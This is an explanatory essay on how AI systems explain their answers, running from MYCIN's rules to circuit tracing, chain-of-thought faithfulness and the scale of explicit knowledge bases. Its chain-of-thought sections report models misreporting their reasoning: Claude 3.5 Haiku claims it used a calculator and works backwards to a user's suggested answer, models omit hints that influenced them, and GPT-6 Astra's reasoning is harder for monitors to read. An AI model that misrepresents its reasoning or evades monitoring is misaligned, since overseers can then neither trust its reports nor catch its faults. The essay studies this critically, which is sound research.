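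Knowing the reason for a rule matters most when someone should break it. Tetracycline won't kill a young child, but an infection might, and a doctor who knows that the rule protects teeth can decide that the infection is the greater danger. It also helps people check the rule. Clancey's 1993 recollection gives the age limit as seven, not eight. The rule alone doesn't show which is right, but someone who knows the reason can look up when the drug stops harming teeth.

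Clancey found other gaps when he tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules through a tutoring program called GUIDON. One rule checks that the patient is over 17 before it checks whether the patient is an alcoholic. The order of two conditions joined by "and" makes no logical difference, but MYCIN tested them in order, so putting age first stopped it from asking whether a small child drank. Nothing in the rule indicates that the age condition is there for that purpose.

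The overall strategy was hidden in the same way. MYCIN decided whether the patient had meningitis, then whether it was bacterial, and then which bacteria to treat. This sensible progression from general to specific existed only in the order in which rule writers had written their conditions. In other places, the order had no medical reason. MYCIN tried rules by number, and the numbers depended on when someone had entered the rules. The true reason it asked about alcoholism before steroids was that the alcoholism rule was number 535 and the steroids rule was number 543.

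### Two repairs

Clancey rebuilt MYCIN's rules as a new system, NEOMYCIN, which stated its strategy separately from its medical knowledge. One of its strategic rules is "If there are unusual causes, then pursue them", which comes after a rule about common causes. Neither rule names a disease. If the current hypothesis is bacterial meningitis, the program looks up the organisms labeled as unusual causes in its medical knowledge and investigates each in turn. The program can then report the reason for a line of questioning. Rebuilding the rules took many hours with the people who had written them, because the rules didn't record what each condition was for.

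A strategy doesn't explain the medical reasons for a rule, however, so Clancey wrote a demonstration program that related MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis to the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For a rule linking alcoholism to one form of meningitis, the program explained that alcoholic patients can breathe organisms from the mouth and throat into their lungs and have weaker defences. The reader still had to know how the organisms get from the lungs to the lining of the brain.

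William Swartout instead recorded the reasons behind a program while it was being written. His test case was an MIT program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in slightly larger amounts. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) includes the old program's account of how it handled myxedema, a thyroid disease. It had added myxedema to one list, removed it from another and set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. Most of this was bookkeeping, and the account included no medical reason for lowering the dose. The programmer had used the medical reasons to write the program, but the program could run without them. Swartout compared it to someone who bakes a cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder.

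Swartout's system, XPLAIN, generated much of the dosing program from two bodies of knowledge. The first contained causal facts, for example that too much digitalis can disturb the heart's natural pacing and lead to a dangerous rhythm, and that low potassium or high calcium in the blood can do the same. The second contained general principles of treatment, such as reducing the dose when a patient has a finding that contributes to a danger the drug also causes.

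XPLAIN searched the causal facts for findings that fitted this principle. It found low potassium and high calcium, wrote an instruction for each, and recorded the principle and facts it had used. When a doctor asked why the finished program needed a potassium level, the answer could therefore include the danger to the heart as well as the instruction to reduce the dose.

XPLAIN could not explain its numerical constants. In one example, the program responds to high calcium by multiplying a dose of 0.25 by 0.8, which reduces it to 0.20. The old program had used 0.75 for the same condition. XPLAIN relied on the developer for such constants, so it could explain why the dose should fall but not why it should fall by a fifth.

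### Derivation and justification

Building XPLAIN exposed a medical mistake in the old program. The principle about dangerous findings applied only if the finding's effect added to the drug's, and myxedema didn't meet that condition. Swartout (1983) reports in *XPLAIN* that he went back to the medical literature and found that myxedema slows the kidneys' removal of digitalis, so the drug builds up in the body, rather than making patients more sensitive to it. The program should have included the disease in its calculation of how fast the drug leaves the body.

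The old program's account of myxedema had nonetheless been faithful. The program had set the factor to 0.67 because the doctor had reported the disease, but that step rested on a medical error.

A justification, unlike a derivation, gives reasons for accepting the facts and rules themselves. MYCIN provided derivations, which a doctor could use to catch a wrong answer or a rule that didn't suit the patient. But to object to the rule itself, the doctor had to know the relevant medicine already. Yu and colleagues hoped MYCIN would help doctors with less experience of an infection, and those doctors were the least likely to have that knowledge.

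Justifications are also limited, because each reason can have a further reason behind it. Clancey notes that a full explanation of the tetracycline rule soon reaches the theory of chemical bonds. Every system has to stop explaining at some point, and XPLAIN stopped at its causal facts, which people had supplied.

An explanation can also be satisfying but false. Medical students learned that bacterial meningitis lowers glucose in the spinal fluid because bacteria eat glucose. Clancey says biologists have discredited this explanation, although it still helps students remember that low glucose is a useful sign of the disease. A program that printed this explanation would gain credibility from a false reason.

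By 1993, Clancey preferred to call justifications design rationales, which record why people wrote a rule and help others improve it. He no longer thought of them as objective documentation that the rule is correct. His program for infections attached reasons to existing rules, and many physicians can't explain how they arrived at the rules they follow. XPLAIN had an advantage here because its reasons had produced its instructions, so they accurately recorded how the program was made even when the medicine was wrong.

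### What did 0.8 mean?

MYCIN's derivations were full of certainty factors, and their meaning was less clear than the English around them. Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan developed them for MYCIN in the mid-1970s, and they became the standard way to handle uncertainty in rule-based systems, according to Heckerman (2016), in *The Certainty-Factor Model*. When evidence supports a conclusion, the original definition measures how much of the remaining doubt it removes:

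```
CF = (probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before)
```

If a symptom raises the probability of a disease from 50% to 75%, it removes half of the doubt, so its certainty factor is 0.5. If two rules support the same conclusion with factors x and y, MYCIN combines them as x + y(1 − x), so two factors of 0.5 give 0.75.

MYCIN's definition of a certainty factor is inconsistent with its formula for combining them. Suppose that two symptoms are each three times as common in people with the disease as in people without it, and that they occur independently within each group. Starting from 50%, the first symptom raises the probability to 75% and the second raises it to 90%. The second symptom removes 0.15 of the 0.25 doubt that remained, so its factor is 0.6. Its factor would have been 0.5 if it had come first. But a MYCIN rule stores only one number, and using 0.5 for both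 symptoms gives a final probability of 87.5% instead of 90%.

The error is small here, but *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* shows that the inconsistency is general. It proposes keeping the combining formulas and redefining the factors to fit them. Infinitely many probabilistic definitions then work, all based on how much more likely the evidence is if the conclusion is true than if it is false. This makes the arithmetic consistent but doesn't establish which definition, if any, a physician had in mind when choosing 0.8.

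Physicians may not have meant MYCIN's factors purely as probabilities. Clancey found that the factors in its causal rules generally mixed the strength of the evidence with how important it was to consider a diagnosis when choosing treatment. A factor of 0.4 for *E. coli* could therefore mean that it was a fairly likely cause, or a less likely one that would be dangerous to leave untreated. Both are good reasons to prescribe a drug that kills it, which may help explain how MYCIN did so well with such unclear numbers. But a doctor who read 0.4 as a probability could be badly misled.

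Shortliffe himself later argued, with Heckerman in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, that belief networks (another name for the Bayesian networks that Kautz favours) overcome many limitations of the certainty-factor model because they are firmly based on probability theory. The numbers in a belief network are probabilities under stated conditions, so people can compare them with the records of past patients.

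## How well can a neural network's answers be explained?

MYCIN explained its advice by translating the rules it had just run. A neural network has no such rules to translate, so researchers can instead score the inputs by their effect on the output, try to work out the computation inside the network or, with a language model, read the reasoning it writes before it answers. Each approach gives people an explanation they can read, but the explanation may not match what the network did. How accurately an explanation reports what produced the output is called its faithfulness, which needs to be tested separately.

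### Scoring the inputs

Feature attribution scores each input by its influence on the output. It is a post hoc explanation, meaning that a separate method produces it after the fact. One simple version multiplies the value of an input by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as that input changes:

```
attribution of input i = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ
```

Here xᵢ is the input's value, f is the output score and ∂f/∂xᵢ is the gradient. In the lending network with h1 and h2, the gradients are 2 for employment and −2 for debt. For an applicant with a job and no debt, the attribution is 1 × 2 = 2 for employment and 0 × −2 = 0 for debt. These attributions and the network's constant of −1 add up to the full score of 1.

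Attributions still need careful reading. The network would have refused the same applicant if she had been in debt, so a score of 0 for debt does not mean that debt had no influence. The threshold unit gets the same attributions because it computes the same function, although it has no hidden units. Attribution describes how the output depends on the inputs, so two networks that work differently inside can have identical attributions.

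For an image classifier, the inputs are pixels, and their scores form a saliency map, a picture that highlights the most influential pixels. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that researchers had often chosen methods because the maps looked good. They proposed tests that any faithful map should pass. In one, they replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, starting from the layers nearest the output. A map that explains what the network has learned should change greatly as those weights are replaced. In another, they trained networks on images with random labels. Such a network can't learn which features distinguish a handwritten 0 from a 7, so its map shouldn't highlight them.

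Some methods produced much the same map even when the network's weights were random. In an example from *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), maps of the plain gradient for a picture of a bird changed a lot as the weights became random, but the bird's outline remained visible when the method multiplied the gradient by the input. Only two of the methods fully passed, according to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023). Many produced a sensible-looking explanation for an image of a 0 even though the network had been trained on random labels and was only guessing.

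The formula suggests why. If a digit is white on a black background, the background pixels have the value 0, so their attributions are 0 whatever the gradient is. The map will show the shape of the digit even if the weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues compared the failures to edge detection, which finds outlines without a trained model.

Passing these tests is only a minimum requirement. A map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. Even an accurate map that highlights a bird's beak shows only where the influential pixels were, not what the network did with them.

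### Three concepts in two neurons

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to identify the computation that produces a network's answers. Individual neurons (the units of the network) are hard to interpret because most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things. Researchers suspect that the cause is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a pattern across many neurons for each concept.

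Two neurons can represent three concepts. For example, one neuron's value can be a horizontal position on a clock face and the other's a vertical position. Each concept is an arrow of length 1 from the centre, pointing to 12, 4 or 8 o'clock. The network adds up the arrows for the concepts that are present. To check for a concept, it measures how far the total extends in the direction of that concept's arrow.

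| Concepts present | Reading for a concept that is present | Reading for a concept that is absent |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 |
| One | 1 | −0.5 |
| Two | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | – |

A positive reading identifies the right concepts in every case except the last, where the three arrows cancel out as if no concept were present. Superposition therefore works best when few concepts occur together. This is usually true of text, since a sentence about Dallas is unlikely to also mention tetracycline.

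A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the arrows. It is a second network, trained on activations from the first, that has to rebuild each activation from a long list of patterns while using only a few at a time. These patterns are known as features. Training minimises the sum of two quantities:

```
reconstruction error + λ × penalty for active features
```

The number λ sets the size of the penalty for using more features. Researchers then label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

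The features often don't match the concepts that people have in mind. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a close relative of the sparse autoencoder on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all twelve, but each feature covered only some of them. The features became narrower as the list of features grew longer.

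A specific feature can also take over cases from a general one, so that the general feature responds, for example, to U.S. cities except New York and Los Angeles. An investigator who had labelled that feature "U.S. cities" and found it inactive on a passage about New York might wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the city. Even the longest list, with 30 million features, left a reconstruction error of about 22% on Haiku.

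### Tracing an answer

Circuit tracing connects features into an account of how a model produced one particular output. Ameisen and colleagues' method works like this:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a network of mostly inactive features that imitates part of the model. It stands in for the layers that process information at each word, but not for attention, which moves information between words.
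2. Run a prompt and record which features are active. Add "error nodes" to make up the difference between the stand-in and the real model, and hold attention fixed.
3. Calculate how strongly each feature drives later ones, by multiplying its activation by the rate at which the later feature responds.
4. Remove the weak connections and group related features by hand.
5. Suppress or replace features in the real model and check whether the output changes as the trace predicts.

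Step 3 applies the same attribution formula between parts of the network instead of from its inputs to its output. Step 5 is the main test of faithfulness, because the stand-in could reach the same answer as the network through different calculations.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A simplified version looks like this:

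```
Dallas  →  Texas          ─┐
                           ├→  say Austin  →  "Austin"
capital →  say a capital  ─┘

Dallas  ───────────────────────────────────→  "Austin"
```

The upper route has an intermediate step that appears in neither the question nor the answer. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing the features in the real model.

| Change | New output |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | Other state capitals |
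| Suppress the "say a capital" features | Words that are not capitals |
| Replace the Texas features with California features | "Sacramento" |

This is strong evidence that the model used Texas to get to Austin. The result looks a little like a derivation from two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. But the model also connects Dallas directly to Austin, as if it had partly memorised the pair, and both routes contribute to the output.

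### How the model adds 36 and 59

The model's own account of its method can differ from the trace. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly adds 36 and 59, and the trace contains two main routes that run side by side:

| Route | What the features represent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rough size | A number near 36 plus a number near 60 | About 92 |
| Last digit | A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 | Ends in 5 |

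The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got there, it described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. They also traced this longer conversation and found the same features as before. The description was partly right, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9, but it used a rough estimate instead of carrying the 1.

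Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add through whatever changes to its weights produced better answers, and nothing required its explanation to match how it adds. The explanation would pass most checks a user could make, because the method it describes is valid and leads to the correct total.

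Experiments on the real model mostly supported the trace. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a final 6, the model confidently answered 98, as if both numbers had ended in 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91. The trace correctly predicted which part of the answer would change, but not always the new value.

### What the traces miss

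Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their traces gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Other figures show gaps between the stand-in and the real model. In a small 18-layer test model, on prompts that excluded the easiest predictions, a stand-in without error nodes predicted the same next word as the original about half the time. The influence of one feature on another in a trace had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature from the real model. That is good for a method of forming hypotheses, but many individual connections could still be wrong. When researchers made the same change to the stand-in and the real model, the two responded similarly one layer later but diverged over further layers.

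Holding attention fixed creates a more basic problem. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended and offered the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The trace for its answer, B, mostly showed the model retrieving the letter next to the correct option. It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, which is the step that most needs explaining. That step depended on where the model directed its attention, and the method doesn't account for this.

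The stand-in can also simplify a computation that the real model does in several steps. On a prompt about Copenhagen, a version with separate features for each layer had a path of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version merged them into the first layer. This makes the trace shorter and easier to read, but it may also make it less faithful to the real model.

A trace is therefore much better evidence that a step took place than that nothing else did. Lindsey and colleagues warn that finding no dangerous reasoning with their method would be only modest evidence that the model was safe. The work is also slow for a system that answers millions of questions, since a trained person usually needs an hour or two to understand one trace. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and elsewhere have nevertheless replicated and extended the method, as Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues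 describe on the Neuronpedia website.

### The words a model is ready to write

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a different way of finding intermediate steps. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which turns the activations in the middle of a model into a ranked list of words. (A Jacobian is a table of gradients.) For each layer, the researchers measured how small changes in the activations affected what the model might write at that point or later, then averaged the results over a thousand samples of text. The lens uses this average to list the words that an activation generally makes the model more likely to write, even if the model doesn't write them this time.

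For example, one prompt reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in its middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. They made similar swaps on 50 questions with a known intermediate step, and the answer changed as predicted in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

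Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for the patterns that the lens can read. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations, so they tested whether the rest was mainly responsible for the model's answers. They found the model's pattern for an intermediate concept without using the lens, and split it into the part inside the J-space and the part outside it. Swapping only the inside part produced the predicted answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the much larger outside part. When they swapped the outside part and also stopped it from affecting the J-space, the rate fell to 6%.

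A further experiment shows why the list of words is not an explanation by itself. The model read a Spanish passage, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens. The researchers swapped it for "French". When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, the model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word was just as visible in the second task, but swapping it did not change the result.

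In the other experiment, the model continued a passage whose lines all had about the same width. It broke its own lines in roughly the right place, so it must have been tracking their length, but numbers appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked a question that required the count. So the lens may show words that play no part in the answer and leave out information that does.

The lens also works mainly with concepts whose name is a single token (the unit of text that a model reads and writes, often a word). Swaps were less successful in a test of whether the same swap works for many different questions. Swapping France for China, for example, should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. The predicted answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and badly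 for number words. According to Anthropic, the J-space isn't involved in most of what a language model does, including recalling simple facts and using correct grammar. Outside Anthropic, Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduced a small example on an open model.

One test by Gurnee and colleagues bears on whether people can rely on a model's written reasoning. They told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about an old painting. As the model copied the sentence, "nine" and then "seven" appeared in the lens, although the text it wrote contained no arithmetic.

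### Reasoning in writing

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. The model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for those that follow. The chain of thought can therefore help produce the answer, which an explanation written afterwards cannot do. But the model also computes things it doesn't write down, so the answer may not depend on the written steps.

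Lindsey and colleagues traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation as it wrote out its reasoning on some mathematical problems. When it had to find the square root of 0.64, its written reasoning was faithful: the trace showed it using the square root of 64, as it had written. Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had no access to one, and the trace showed no sign of a real calculation.

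In one version of the cosine problem, the user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The model still had to give the cosine first and then multiply it by 5. The trace showed it working backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5 and writing 0.8 as the cosine. The true value, in radians, is about 0.755, so a reader who checked with a calculator might take 0.8 for ordinary rounding. Lindsey and colleagues exposed the problem by suggesting different answers, and each time the model's reasoning ended at the suggested number. When they did the same with the square root of 64, the model kept getting 8.

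Researchers can run simpler tests without looking inside the model. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this research, describes experiments on Claude models that cut the models' written reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or reworded it. If the answer stays the same after most of the reasoning is cut, the model probably didn't need that reasoning. If an inserted mistake changes the answer, the answer depended at least partly on the written reasoning.

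Another common test is to ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that the user favours option C. If the answer changes to C, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. If this happens on 30 questions and the chain of thought mentions the hint on 12 of them, the model scores 40%. The score is approximate, because models don't always give the same answer twice and some of the 30 answers might have changed without the hint. It also covers only influences that the researcher planted. Anthropic's researchers ran a study of this kind in 2025, and its title, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, summarises the result.

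Models trained to reason at length before answering seem to explain their answers more faithfully. *Lie to Me* cites a comparison in which QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were substantially more faithful than similar models without that training. The comparison used a single set of exam questions and only one kind of hint, about what the user believed. All three models are also now old.

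Planted hints might also make models look worse than they are in ordinary use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) avoids them by looking for contradictions in a model's answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again to the reverse question. If it gives a plausible argument each time, at least one argument must be wrong, and a general tendency to say yes may explain both answers better than the arguments do. Models that reason at length did better on this test too, but were not entirely faithful.

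An unfaithful chain of thought can still be useful. A model that leaves out the hint may still write down most of the steps it needed for a hard problem, and someone checking for bad behaviour may find it in those steps. Researchers use the term monitorability for how well people or other programs can detect such behaviour by reading the reasoning. Monitorability is separate from faithfulness, and *Lie to Me* notes that a model can seem faithful and still be hard to monitor if it omits key factors.

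Monitorability can get worse from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. Gizmodo quotes the model's safety card as calling the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

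The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. The company found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, and it judged Astra less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. But it concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought. A developer that relies on one model's reasoning will have to test the next model's reasoning too.

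### Investigating a refusal

Suppose a lender uses a language model to assess loan applications, and the model refuses one after writing that the applicant's debts are too high. An investigator without access to the model's weights can still rerun the application with smaller debts and everything else the same. If the model now approves it consistently, the debts made a difference. The investigator can also change something that the written explanation leaves out, such as the applicant's address. If that changes the decision, the explanation omitted something important.

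The investigator can then lower the debt figure in the written reasoning and let the model continue from there. If the model still refuses, the written figure probably wasn't decisive. Someone with access to the weights could also look for a concept inside the model, such as a judgement about the applicant's neighbourhood, then suppress it and see whether the decision changes. The result would be good evidence about this decision, provided the tools could find the concept.

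Each of these tests depends on someone thinking of the right thing to change, so none can show that the investigator has found every influence on the decision. They also can't show that the model will treat the next applicant the same way. Even if changing the address doesn't affect the decision for this applicant, it might for someone whose debts are closer to the limit.

With MYCIN, a doctor who wanted to know whether a patient's address had affected the advice could look through the rules and answers the program had used. If the address wasn't among them, it hadn't directly influenced the advice. No current method gives that assurance about an answer from a large language model.

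## Does explicit knowledge stay readable as it grows?

MYCIN had a few hundred rules, and each piece of advice depended on only some of them. A system with an adult's everyday knowledge would need millions of statements. Several writers on AI safety doubt that people could understand such a system much better than they understand a neural network. They argue that explicit systems have seemed readable largely because they were small and people gave their parts English names.

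### What the labels contribute

The argument about names comes from John Wentworth's *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022). His example is a causal diagram in which the season affects how much it rains and how often people run their sprinklers. Both wet the pavement, which makes it slippery. The diagram looks very easy to understand, but a program that calculates with it doesn't use the words, so with different labels the same program could describe how well Wentworth sleeps.

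| Node | Pavement | Sleep |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Season | Season |
| G2 | Rain | Room temperature |
| G3 | Sprinkler | Exercise |
| G4 | Wet pavement | Sleep quality |
| G5 | Slippery pavement | Productivity the next day |

In both cases G1 affects G2 and G3, which both affect G4, which affects G5. If someone deleted the last two columns, the program would calculate exactly as before, but a reader would not know what the program was about.

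Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, made fun of a similar mistake in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). He used the term "wishful mnemonic" for a name that describes what a programmer hopes a piece of code will do. A researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND may mislead many people, himself most of all. McDermott advises him to call it "G0034" and see if he can still convince anyone that it does some part of understanding, in a passage that *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces. According to Jocelyn Ireson-Paine's summary of the paper, McDermott spent three pages on the abuse of "is a", which explicit systems use to label links such as "a moose is a mammal". An English speaker knows a great deal about what it means to be a mammal, but the program may use the link only to copy properties from one record to another.

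Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) describes the same habit in how tests are named. Researchers name a benchmark after the skill they hope it measures, and a high score then leads to headlines claiming that computers read better than people.

A misleading label can do damage in a system that otherwise works perfectly. Suppose the lender's form has a box marked "employment", and many applicants tick it if they have ever had a job. The knowledge base records them as employed, the inference engine applies the rule correctly, and the derivation looks fine. Reading the knowledge base would not reveal the mistake, because the mistake is in the connection between the word "employed" and the applicants. Philosophers and AI researchers call this connection symbol grounding.

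### Checking what a symbol stands for

Wentworth argues that interpretability is entirely about connecting the parts of a model to things in the world. If researchers find a neuron that reliably responds to trees and nothing else, they have interpreted it. A node labelled "tree" in a logical or probabilistic model needs the same test, since the label doesn't prove that the node responds to trees. He concludes that people are no better at interpreting such models than at interpreting neural networks. He even sees an advantage in networks, because their parts have no labels that could make people think they know what the parts mean.

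He is right that both need testing, but a label makes the test easier to start. An auditor who doubts the label "employed" can compare fifty applications with payroll records. With a neural network, the auditor would first have to find a pattern that might represent employment, and the features researchers extract often don't match the concepts people have in mind.

Rules also reduce the number of tests needed. If "employed" and "in debt" are accurate and the rule is the one the lender wants, nobody has to test "approve" separately. An explicit system can define thousands of concepts in terms of a few that people have checked. In a trained network, accurate inputs don't guarantee that an internal pattern has the meaning an investigator assigned to it.

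These advantages depend on people having chosen the labels and written the rules. Commenters on Wentworth's post pointed out that nobody would have time to label a billion nodes. If an algorithm produced a probabilistic model of that size, the model would be a black box too. One commenter thought the important word in "deep learning" was "learning". A person can design a small network in which every neuron has a clear meaning, and people designed most of the logical and probabilistic models that have a reputation for being readable.

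Another commenter argued that people's labelling mistakes should be easier to correct than those of an opaque process. Someone replied in the same discussion that the comparison must be between systems that can solve the same problems. A logical model could in principle solve any problem that deep learning can, but not if a person has to write the whole structure by hand. A program would have to generate much of it, and then there would be no human labels to correct.

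Even so, the difference in degree could be large. A commenter on Wentworth's post imagined two models that solve the same problem, a probabilistic one with 5 unlabelled parameters and a neural network with 5,000. The smaller model is easier to understand. But if the models had a trillion and a quadrillion parameters, nobody could understand either, and the thousandfold difference in size would hardly matter. The commenter proposed a more modest title for the post, to the effect that logical and probabilistic systems can be giant inscrutable messes too.

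Knowing a system's structure can help even when its contents are unreadable. If researchers discovered that part of a neural network was running a standard algorithm for reasoning about probabilities, using a huge table of learned probabilities, they would regard this as great progress even if they couldn't interpret the table. People who build a Bayesian network already know the algorithm because they chose it, so they can concentrate on the table without wondering whether the system is doing some other kind of calculation.

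People also successfully maintain some large explicit models. A commenter who works on probabilistic programming cited the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan software and the GLEAMviz epidemic simulator. Perhaps no one understands all of Unity, but a programmer can find and change the part that makes objects fall. Size alone therefore doesn't make explicit knowledge unreadable. But each of these models covers a subject that people already know how to describe in equations and code, so explicit knowledge might not stay readable in a general system.

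### Where would "tires are usually black" be stored?

Steven Byrnes's *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?* (2025) tests the hope for a readable general AI by asking whether its programmers would write "tires are usually black" into its source code.

If programmers would write into the code that tyres are black, they'd also have to write every other fact of that kind, including that there are many types of tyre, that some aren't black, and that black ones stop looking black when they are muddy. Byrnes thinks this is unrealistic, and that the code would become too long and complicated for anyone to understand anyway. If the programmers wouldn't write these facts down, the system must have a learning algorithm that discovers them. That algorithm might be short and clear, but the algorithm that produced GPT-3, an early large language model, was also short and clear, and people routinely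 describe GPT-3 as inscrutable.

*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), by a blogger called 1a3orn, attributes the difficulty of interpreting models of text to their subject matter. Text can be about anything, including things that couldn't exist, so a model that predicts all of it well needs to represent much of the world. 1a3orn therefore expects any model that predicts text as well as GPT-4, OpenAI's main model in 2023, to be very hard to interpret at first, whatever its form. The post adds that neural networks are easier to study than the other systems known to be generally intelligent. Researchers can record every number in a network exactly, whereas just measuring the strength of connections in a brain is a huge task.

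The prediction is hard to test because nobody has built an equivalent of GPT-4 any other way. The complexity of a subject also can't fully explain why a network is hard to read, because superposition, in which a network represents several concepts with the same neurons, adds difficulty that the subject doesn't require. The three concepts in the clock-face example would be easy to understand if each had its own neuron.

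Cole Wyeth's *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025) makes a related argument about the dream of an elegant, fully understood program for intelligence. Wyeth thinks a fairly short program could achieve intelligence, but that it would learn and modify itself until "it looks like noise". He gives several reasons, some of them mathematical, though he describes the post as intuitive speculation.

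The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that can generate it. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to a certain complexity must be about that complex itself, so no short program can learn to predict all complex sequences.

Compression is another reason explicit knowledge may become harder to read as it grows. A program can use a pattern in a file to make the file shorter, so a file that can't be shortened any further has no patterns left and looks random. If understanding something means compressing it, a system that understands the world extremely well should contain something that looks random from outside.

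Neither result shows that complex knowledge has to be unreadable. An encyclopedia is far more complex than a poem in Legg's sense, but a reader can understand each article. This is partly because the encyclopedia isn't fully compressed. It repeats words, follows conventions and states things a reader could work out. A knowledge base can include the same kinds of redundancy if its builders accept that it will be larger and slower. Wyeth's argument applies most strongly to systems under pressure to be as compact as possible.

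There may also be an answer to Byrnes's question between hand-written code and opaque learning. A program could learn that tyres are usually black and store that fact in a known, readable format, as decision-tree algorithms already do with simpler facts. We don't yet know whether such a format can hold a general system's knowledge. One promising approach, mentioned in the discussion of Wentworth's post, is Bayesian program synthesis, which searches for short programs that explain the data, using building blocks that people have chosen to be meaningful. One such system learned to model handwritten characters, but a model of the whole world might be a billion times more complicated.

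### Readable statements and a verified whole

People worried about the size of explicit systems before modern deep learning. In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, Cherniak (1988) estimated the size of a program that represented everything in a human mind as separate items. He counted words, concepts, facts, goals, memories of events, things a person can recognise and movements they can make, and arrived at about 3 million items, though he considered anything from 1 million to 10 million plausible.

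Reading 3 million items at one a minute would take a full-time reader about 25 years. But 3 million items form 4.5 trillion pairs, and two statements that each look reasonable may conflict. Cherniak expected the program to be full of exceptions and shortcuts, with each part depending on many others. He concluded that nobody could reasonably establish that it was correct and complete. (He also reports Lenat's early estimate that a knowledge base of everyday facts would take about 300 programmer-years. Cyc had taken roughly 2,000 by 2023.)

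Cherniak also calculated how long it would take to check that a set of beliefs is consistent by trying every combination of true and false. He imagined a computer that tests one combination in the time light takes to cross a proton. Even if it ran for 20 billion years, longer than the universe has existed, it couldn't finish checking 138 independent propositions, which a person could read in a few minutes.

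Modern programs for checking consistency use much better methods than this and often handle thousands of propositions. But they succeed when a problem has structure they can exploit, and no known method is fast on every problem.

People who need secure software partly solve this problem by restricting how programmers may write it, for instance by using a language in which certain errors are impossible. This makes it much easier to prove things about the finished program than about one produced by arbitrary means. It favours explicit systems over trained networks, since people can choose the restrictions before they begin writing an explicit system.

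Limits on what a program can contain matter more for predicting its behavior than how readable it is. Consider a program that takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, otherwise triples it and adds 1, and repeats this until it reaches 1. Anyone can understand the instructions, but mathematicians have never proved that the program stops for every starting number. A decision tree always finishes because it can't contain a loop, but it is also much less powerful than a general-purpose program.

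### Two to the power of n

The mathematics of neural networks gives one way to measure how quickly a model grows beyond what a person can read. Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes on a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. A unit is "on" if its sum is positive and "off" if not. Once we know which units are on, the rest of the calculation is a single weighted sum.

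The lending network had no such adjustment. If h1 and h2 become ReLUs, the verdicts stay the same but the formula now depends on the applicant:

| Applicant | h1 | h2 | Formula | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
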